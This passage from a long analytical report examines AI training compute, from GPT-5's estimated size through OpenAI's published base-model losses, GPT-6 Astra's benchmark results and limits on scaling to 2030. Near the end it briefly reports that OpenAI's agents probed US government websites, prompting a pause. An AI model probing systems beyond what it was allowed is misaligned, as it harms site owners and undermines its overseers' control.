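OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's training compute either. Epoch AI considers the exact numbers uncertain but thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more. It has also estimated that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, the previous model, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4 used at least that much, GPT-5 used at least 9 × 10²⁵, or about four times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 therefore plausibly used 4 to 10 times as much compute as GPT-4, with the upper end based on GPT-4.5's compute. This range is rough because it rests on estimates for three models, which their developers have not confirmed.

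GPT-5's speed and price also suggested a smaller model. It responded so quickly that Wildeford thought OpenAI had probably built it on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 rather than on GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a sixtieth and a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's prices. But speed and price are weak evidence of how much training compute a model took, because a small model trained on far more data than is compute-optimal can take a lot of compute to train and still be fast and cheap to run.

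All of these figures leave out the experiments that come before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

### Why OpenAI did not train a giant GPT-5

One reason is that post-training offered more improvement for the money. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and, with the reasoning methods of late 2024, improve the model at least as much. While that was true, a company with limited chips had little reason to start another huge pre-training run.

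OpenAI could still have done both by applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a large model, and developers need many experiments to make it work. Suitable problems also take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

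A simpler obstacle to training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, half the usual figure for a GPT-5-class model, would need at least 200,000 and probably more. Scaling up GPT-4's reported run a hundredfold would take about 800,000 H100s for three months, more than OpenAI had altogether. The company also needed chips to serve its users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. The run would probably also have had to spread over several data centres, which is less efficient and had already complicated the training of GPT-4.5.

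Serving cost may have mattered too. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, which would give OpenAI a strong incentive to give them a cheap model. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

These explanations are all inferences by outsiders. The chip shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train a model 100 times GPT-4's size, but not why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5. The high returns to post-training and the pressure to release something soon better explain the drop in compute.

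### A large step from GPT-4 and a small one from o3

The apparent size of GPT-5's improvement depends mostly on which earlier model it is compared with. The table shows Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores and the time horizons that METR (2026) published in January, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Earlier model | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, from GPT-4 | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points |
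| ECI, from o3-pro | 148.0 | 150.0 | 2.0 points |
| Time horizon, from GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 214 minutes (117–480) | 61-fold |
| Time horizon, from o3 | 121 minutes (74–201) | 214 minutes (117–480) | 1.8-fold |

On the index, o3-pro had already achieved over nine-tenths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On METR's measure, o3 had achieved about 86% of the doublings between the two models. METR's confidence intervals for GPT-5 and o3 overlap, but this makes it look less certain than it is which model is better. The intervals allow for the possibility that METR had chosen a completely different set of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones.

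METR's time-horizon estimates have also changed since the launch. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdko compared this with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 was only about 25%. METR's new suite, which has more long tasks, raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for GPT-4 by 35%. The gap between them grew from 25-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed.

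In March 2026, METR found that its curve-fitting software mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lengthen the estimated horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. According to METR (2026), the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% while the others stayed the same, it would be 171 minutes, which is 49 times GPT-4's and 1.4 times o3's. Neither comparison would change much. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026), has warned that many people overstate its precision, and that caution applies to these multiples.

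Early testers mostly compared GPT-5 with the best models they already had. Wildeford found that it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 at fixing software, about level with Google's and xAI's models on science questions, and below Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its gain on FrontierMath's difficult mathematics problems was only as large as the trend predicted. Its time horizon was slightly below Wildeford's forecast of 2 hours 54 minutes, but well within his 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in his field. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 was a small step in intelligence and a larger one in usefulness, because it was fast and cheap and made fewer false claims.

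Epoch AI, however, compared whole GPT generations and found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hardly any benchmarks cover all three models, because most tests that GPT-3 could partly do were nearly solved before GPT-5 arrived. Epoch AI therefore used tests that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with, which favours large gains in both steps. On METR's original task suite, which covers all three models, the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

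Few users felt that whole difference at once, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between.

### Scoring the forecasts

With these figures it is possible to score what people had predicted.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The usual convention: 100 times GPT-4's training compute | Wrong; probably 4 to 10 times |
| Aschenbrenner's trend: about 16 times the raw compute, and roughly a full generation's improvement | Too high on compute, about right on ability |
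| Altman: as large a gap as between GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Nearly right by time horizon (25-fold against 36-fold) |
| Gates: not much better than GPT-4 | Wrong, though it fits the gain over o3 |
| Parakhin: a meaningful improvement needs a model at least 20 times bigger | Wrong; GPT-5 improved a great deal without it |
| Friar: the next model will be an order of magnitude bigger | Fits GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5 |

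Almost everyone who gave or implied a number for GPT-5's training compute overestimated it. Altman's 2023 remark that the era of giant models was ending looks more accurate now than it did then. But the yearly doubling or tripling in model size that he described would also have led to a larger training run than GPT-5's.

**The gain for each tenfold increase in compute** went up. The horizon grew by a factor of about 7 per tenfold increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by a factor of at least 25 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, if GPT-5 used no more than ten times GPT-4's compute. But reasoning training, longer answers and better data contributed to the second figure.

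A rough estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute still lengthens the horizon by a factor of 7. An increase of 4 to 10 times would then lengthen it by a factor of 3 to 7. The actual improvement was 25-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 4 to 8 for everything else. Counted in doublings, training compute explains between a third and three-fifths of the gain. Even this overstates the role of compute, because the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also included better methods, such as training on human feedback. The evidence from GPT-5 therefore favours the view that recent progress came largely from reasoning and better training.

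GPT-5's **gain over the best available model** was small, at 2 points on the ECI and 25% on METR's time horizon as measured at launch. Nobody had forecast this gain precisely, but it is the one most users experienced. Two early testers described that experience accurately when they told Reuters that the leap was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

None of this settles the original disagreement, which was about a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 had perhaps a tenth of that or less, so it didn't test the optimists' prediction or the sceptics'. People who say that GPT-5 refuted scaling, or that its 25-fold longer horizon confirmed it, are wrongly assuming from the name that GPT-5 was the 100-fold scale-up.

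### The case that it still counts against scaling

Some critics accept that GPT-5 was not a giant model but see the lack of one as evidence of diminishing returns. They argue that after more than two years and billions of dollars, OpenAI would have given the GPT-5 name to a much larger and more capable model if it had been able to build one.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, so OpenAI seems to have tried scaling up pretraining again and decided the result did not merit the name. One of GPT-4.5's developers said that data had become a tighter limit than compute for some aspects of the work. Other companies had similar results. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models without clearly outperforming them, and Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it without being markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

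Wildeford had hoped GPT-5 would show what GPT-4.5 could do once it had learned to reason. He worried that OpenAI had instead used a smaller base model, either for speed or because the larger one didn't help. The second reason would be strong evidence that more pre-training no longer gives sufficient returns.

Defenders of scaling reply that GPT-4.5 was only half a GPT step and improved by about as much as half a step should. The hundredfold increase in compute needed for a full step was impossible in 2025, because companies had released new generations faster than anyone could build data centres. At one generation every two years, a developer needs ten times more compute each year, which You considers unrealistic. They answer Wildeford with a third possibility, that reasoning training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 was worthwhile but too slow to develop before the summer. Grok 4 is also weak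 evidence against scale if, as some people suspect, xAI used more compute to try to make up for less efficient methods.

The reply is a weaker answer to the claim that larger models have become a poor investment than to the claim that they have stopped improving. GPT-4.5 may have been exactly on trend, but OpenAI still decided within weeks that it wasn't worth serving at ten times the price of GPT-4o. That decision contradicted the expectation that pre-training scale would remain the best way to spend the next dollar. But it depended on OpenAI being short of chips and on post-training still being a tiny part of its costs, both of which could change. Epoch AI estimated that spending on reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon match spending on pre-training.

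## Did larger models bring new gains in 2026?

OpenAI returned to very large training runs in 2026. It trained GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch AI had expected that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the number of chips suggests it was right. But OpenAI also changed its reinforcement learning, training data and tools over the same period, so Astra's better scores alone don't show how much the extra compute contributed.

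### How large are the new models?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not published parameter counts or training compute for Gemini 3, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or Astra. The chip count is the only official clue to Astra's compute. Tom's Hardware identifies the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 90 to 165 days, the range Epoch AI allowed for GPT-4.5, the run took

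10⁵ × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 to 14.3 million seconds) ≈ 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 40 to 70 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The true figure could easily be outside this range, because OpenAI may have used all the chips for only part of the run or done some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster.

There are only outside estimates for Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov argues in a series of LessWrong posts, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that the size of a flagship model depends heavily on the chips that will serve it, because a very large model has to be spread over many chips with fast links between them. He thinks Google's Ironwood chips let Google and Anthropic serve larger flagships in 2026 and 2027 than OpenAI could with Nvidia's chips. He estimates that training a model of Mythos's class takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 65 times as much as GPT-4. If these estimates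 are right, both companies came close to the hundredfold increase that forecasters had once expected of GPT-5, but they did so three and a half years after GPT-4.

Parameter counts are even less certain. Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, one of Mythos's successors, has a very wide range. The chronology *GPT 6* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying in August 2026 that OpenAI's own inference chips would be useful for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". This suggests that OpenAI's models were still smaller than that, but not how much smaller they were.

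There is no public chip count for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model the result of two years of research and "a beginning point". The Decoder suggested the model might become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3. Better evidence about GPT-5.5's pre-training came out in November.

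### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, which AI companies normally keep secret. He proposed that developers use this number to agree on limits to development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss that scaling laws predict. OpenAI measured how well the models predicted its own computer code, using what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training.

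The second column of the table gives the published values. The third converts them into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | New mathematical results |
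| Next range OpenAI expects to matter | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The model at 0.76 may have been Astra or a close relative. On 1 August, OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with new mathematical results, according to the same chronology.

Even a small drop, from 0.91 to 0.76, has a large effect over a long text because it applies to every token. For a piece of code 100 tokens long, it makes the exact text about three million (e¹⁵) times more probable. This exaggerates the practical gain, since a working program doesn't have to match the original token for token.

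The loss also didn't fall steadily. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was the very large GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. The mainstream models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and their loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. An unreleased OpenAI model had an even lower loss.

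This is strong evidence against the claim that pre-training had plateaued. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as the first confirmation from inside a closed laboratory. But the chart orders the models by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped design the newest models.

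### Could compute alone explain the drop?

The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the reducible part of the loss should have roughly halved if the model at 0.76 took 50 times GPT-4's compute and OpenAI split the increase evenly between parameters and text. The expected fall in total loss also depends on the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this code. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know what that floor is.

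| Assumed floor | GPT-4's reducible loss | Predicted loss with 50 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

If the floor is 0.60, compute alone would explain the whole drop. If it is higher, better methods must have helped. If it is lower, the new model did worse than expected for its compute, perhaps because OpenAI over-trained a smaller network. These numbers are only illustrations, because the formula comes from dense networks and ordinary text, but they show that the published losses fit very different explanations of the improvement.

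The flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is also ambiguous. It can be consistent with the evidence that training methods were becoming several times more efficient each year, because a developer can use better methods either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's prices and response times suggest that it mostly did the second. A chart of loss against date doesn't show those efficiency gains.

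A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have hidden some progress. GPT-4o introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its figures for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to guess. A model as good as GPT-4 would then get a worse score, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly due to how it was measured. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

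The choice of test also matters, because a model that trains on more code will predict code better without necessarily getting better at law or medicine. Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind pre-training gains. The fall in loss is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's base models got better at code, but weaker evidence that they improved equally at everything else.

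One outside result suggests that the measurement isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer, and it scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, put that in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra at the frontier. Most laboratories can't make this comparison because they use other tokenizers. Measuring uncertainty per byte of raw text, as Suleyman suggested, would remove that obstacle.

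### Lower loss and greater ability

Pachocki argues that the new mathematical and cybersecurity abilities emerged because the loss fell. His best evidence is that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the important results started coming only after it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76.

The timing supports him, but the models he compares differed in more than their pre-training. As thezvi argues, nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so two improvements can coincide without one causing the other. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model can predict a programming mistake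 very well because programmers often make it.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly equal base losses, yet GPT-5 already scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is because, as Pachocki acknowledges, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its loss. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

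Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 is even more useful, because GPT-5.5 is the nearest thing to the reasoning version of GPT-4.5 that Wildeford had hoped for. Its base predicts code about as well as GPT-4.5 did, and it also had reasoning training. GPT-4.5's coding disappointed OpenAI, while Brockman presented GPT-5.5 as excellent at coding and as "a new class of intelligence". A lower loss therefore wasn't enough to make a strong coding model in early 2025. The lower loss may still have become valuable once developers had better methods for further training, but this comparison doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have performed with a weaker base.

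Nobody has shown how to forecast abilities from these numbers either. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what to expect at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve could mean either that progress is ending or that each further reduction is becoming more valuable.

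### What Astra could do that earlier models could not

Benchmarks test the finished models, which is what users care about, but their scores don't separate the causes of improvement. Most of the figures here come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort, so the models may have used different amounts of inference-time compute.

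| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| Scientific work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Exploits for recent software flaws (ExploitBench, June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% | not given |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
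| Life-science research tasks (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% | not given |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. Astra nearly completed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved five-sixths, so most of the progress on this test came before Astra's large training run. The tier has only about 40 problems, and Astra's lead over the best Claude model comes from about four of them. Astra's work on open problems is better evidence of a new gain. For example, mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 240 apart, and Astra helped to lower that bound to 186. OpenAI had given earlier models open problems too, but no published experiment separates the effect of the larger run from that of more reasoning training.

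**ARC-AGI-3** puts a model into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends heavily on the harness, the program that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the default harness, in a test that cost $26,000, and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter. The second harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on what it has already worked out. OpenAI says it changed only two settings, neither specifically for this test.

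The harness added 37 points without any change to the model. OpenAI's footnote mentions the changed settings only for Astra, so the scores for Sol and Claude presumably come from the default harness. In that case, Astra still gained about 55 points over Sol under equal conditions. Some of that gain may come from a better base model and some from training on long tasks. Astra is also much better at using long records, which should help in a long game whatever the model's size. It scored 96.3% against Sol's 73.8% on a test of finding items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

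OpenAI ran its **cybersecurity** tests without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its training text might have included discussions of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built the second version in the table from flaws of the previous three months. Sol could exploit few of them, and Astra succeeded seven times as often. Astra also used far fewer output tokens, so longer answers don't explain this gain.

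Another of these tests, SRE-Bench, shows whether repeated attempts could have replaced the newer model. It tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Sol with four attempts did much worse than Astra with one. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its actual score was 68.7%, so there must be many tasks that it almost never solves. Sol might solve some of them with hundreds of attempts, but Astra solved tasks in one attempt that Sol failed in all four, so it wasn't only more reliable on tasks Sol could sometimes solve. Either a larger training run or better reinforcement learning could explain this difference.

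### Were the gains general?

If greater scale raises general capability, Astra should have improved on many unrelated tasks, including ones that OpenAI didn't specifically train it for. OpenAI's announcement gives scores for both Astra and Sol on 31 capability tests, not counting two combined indexes, and Astra scored higher on all 31. The gains varied widely, though, exceeding 20 points on ten tests and staying below 3 on nine.

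Sol had already scored above 90% on four of those nine, including GPQA Diamond, so there was little room to improve. It scored between 47% and 73% on the other five, three of which cover medicine, chemistry and biology. The largest gains were mostly in puzzle games, security, and work that a model carries out with software. A program can check the results of many of these tasks, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments".

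This pattern suggests that training for particular kinds of work explains much of the difference. A larger network should also have improved on tests that depend on broad knowledge, as GPT-4.5 did. The evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the tests and Astra may not have many more parameters than Sol. If Nesov is right about OpenAI's chips, the company may have used much of the extra compute to train a fairly small network for longer.

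With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, and Astra scored 57.2%. A larger model knowing more facts could explain that gap, but Astra scored higher on GPQA Diamond.

Results from independent tests were also mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal and 9 points higher on a test of business workflows. But on tasks adapted from real jobs, Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points lower than Sol's, which means that its work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's.

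The two models scored almost the same on the firm's overall index at launch, with 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. On a later version of the index, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*, Astra scores 53 and Sol 47. The size of the gain from one OpenAI flagship to the next therefore depends on which tests the index includes.

### Did progress speed up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period and includes the best models from all developers. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, when the training compute of the best models was growing slowly. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored about 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

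| Period | Rise in the best ECI score, points a year | OpenAI's base models |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | Loss fell from 0.99 (GPT-3.5) to 0.91 (GPT-4) |
| April 2024 to August 2025 | 14 to 15 | Little change, except for GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | about 16 | Little change at first, then a fall to below 0.8 |

Larger training runs do not easily explain the first acceleration. The spread of reasoning training and longer answers explains it much better. Larger runs returned in 2026 but did not produce a second acceleration of similar size. A difference of one or two points a year is too small to mean much.

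The return on compute can also be roughly estimated. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with 4 to 10 times the compute, a gain of 24 to 40 points per tenfold increase. Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 with, by the estimates above, 4 to 18 times the compute, a gain of 14 to 28 points per tenfold increase. The return therefore probably fell. But the first gain also includes more than two years of other improvements, and the second only about one year, so the decline need not mean that compute itself had become less useful.

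Developers may have needed the larger models just to maintain the pace of progress. Ord had argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning had only a jump or two left before its cost became prohibitive. If he was right, progress would have slowed in 2026 without better base models, and it stayed steady because they arrived in time. The results on SRE-Bench fit this explanation, since Sol seemed unable to do many tasks that Astra could. It also fits the fact that reinforcement learning depends on the base model sometimes succeeding at a task.

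The other reading is that larger models added little beyond what cheaper improvements would have achieved. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch. It came within a point of Astra at under a quarter of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November version of Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multistep professional work and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science, in both cases at less than a third of the cost.

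These cheaper models are weaker evidence against scale than they appear. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained GPT-6.1 Sol on Astra's outputs or how much compute Sol's base model took. If Sol learned from Astra, Astra's large training run helped produce Sol too. GPT-6.2 Astra's gains can't count as an alternative to better pre-training, because its base model has a low loss.

Current evidence makes the first reading somewhat more plausible for research mathematics and difficult security tasks, where Astra did things its predecessors could rarely do. The second reading fits much everyday work better, because cheaper models perform almost as well there. To distinguish between the two, OpenAI would have to give the same reinforcement learning to base models trained with different amounts of compute, then test them with equal numbers of tokens per answer. It has the models to do this but has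 not published such a comparison.

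## How much further can training compute grow by 2030, and what might it buy?

The largest training runs of 2026 probably used about 10²⁷ FLOP each, so runs 10 to 100 times larger would use 10²⁸ to 10²⁹. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, would likely be feasible by 2030. Developers would reach that size around the end of 2029 if they increased training compute fivefold every year, the average rate since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

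### Chips, power and time

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The AI chips sold each quarter provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. A developer can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

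Training compute also depends on the size of single sites. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. A 90-day training run using the whole site at 40% of peak speed would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, then a jump to 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies have already started building the sites where they will train the models of 2028, but have yet to decide on those for 2030.

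Developers can also link several sites, but chips spend more time exchanging data when a run is split over more of them. Erdil (2024) calculated that this would start to limit runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and stop them at about 2 × 10³¹. Processing much more text between updates to the model might raise both limits.

Longer runs are another way to use more compute, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose methods become 3 times as efficient each year, chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, and the run has to finish on a fixed date. A run of T years then delivers effective compute proportional to

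T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Runs should reach that length around May 2027, though the 90% range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

### Text

Nesov, who made the estimates of the 2026 models above, assumes that developers can find about 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text. He estimates that a compute-optimal run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP already needs 160 trillion. The LessWrong discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* says that text data is plausibly somewhat short even at 2026 levels of compute, and likely to be very short by 2028–2030.

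Developers can repeat the text they have, though this works less well than training on new text. Nesov relies on small experiments in which the unique text was only a twenty-fifth of the compute-optimal amount. The lowest loss came from a model five times the compute-optimal size that read the text five times. This took the same compute as a run with enough unique text, because the larger model processed only a fifth as many tokens. Nesov generalises that if a run needs s times as much text as exists, the developer should make the model √s times larger and repeat the text √s times. The experiments used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, so he is extrapolating by ten orders of magnitude.

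### Money and other uses for the chips

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually for the amount of new computing power to quadruple every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, which is hard to imagine unless AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

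Lenders have shown no sign yet of refusing to finance AI compute. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. A separate company borrows money to buy the chips, then leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the sale, promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with that promise and first claim on the assets accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt, while those with neither wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

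The Information reached the opposite conclusion in its account of a panel with executives from three cloud companies, calling capital the main bottleneck. Both conclusions could be right if the leading developers can borrow on terms that smaller firms can't get. But the big companies' finances are under strain too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

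AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying Anthropic customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But revenue from customers also pays for more chips, so in the long run their demand may help training as much as it hinders it.

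Experiments also take a large share of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. OpenAI could therefore have tripled the compute for its final runs without buying more chips, but only by giving up many of the experiments that show which methods are worth using in a large run.

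Developers may also choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Pauses of a few weeks barely change a forecast for 2030, but a lasting agreement between developers could limit growth more than any shortage.

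### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov starts with the chips that serve a model, because a company has little use for a model that is too slow to sell. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. A very large model needs several racks of chips, and each token passes through them in turn. If half the memory holds parameters and half holds the records of users' conversations, a pass through N racks takes at least

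(N + 1) × t/2

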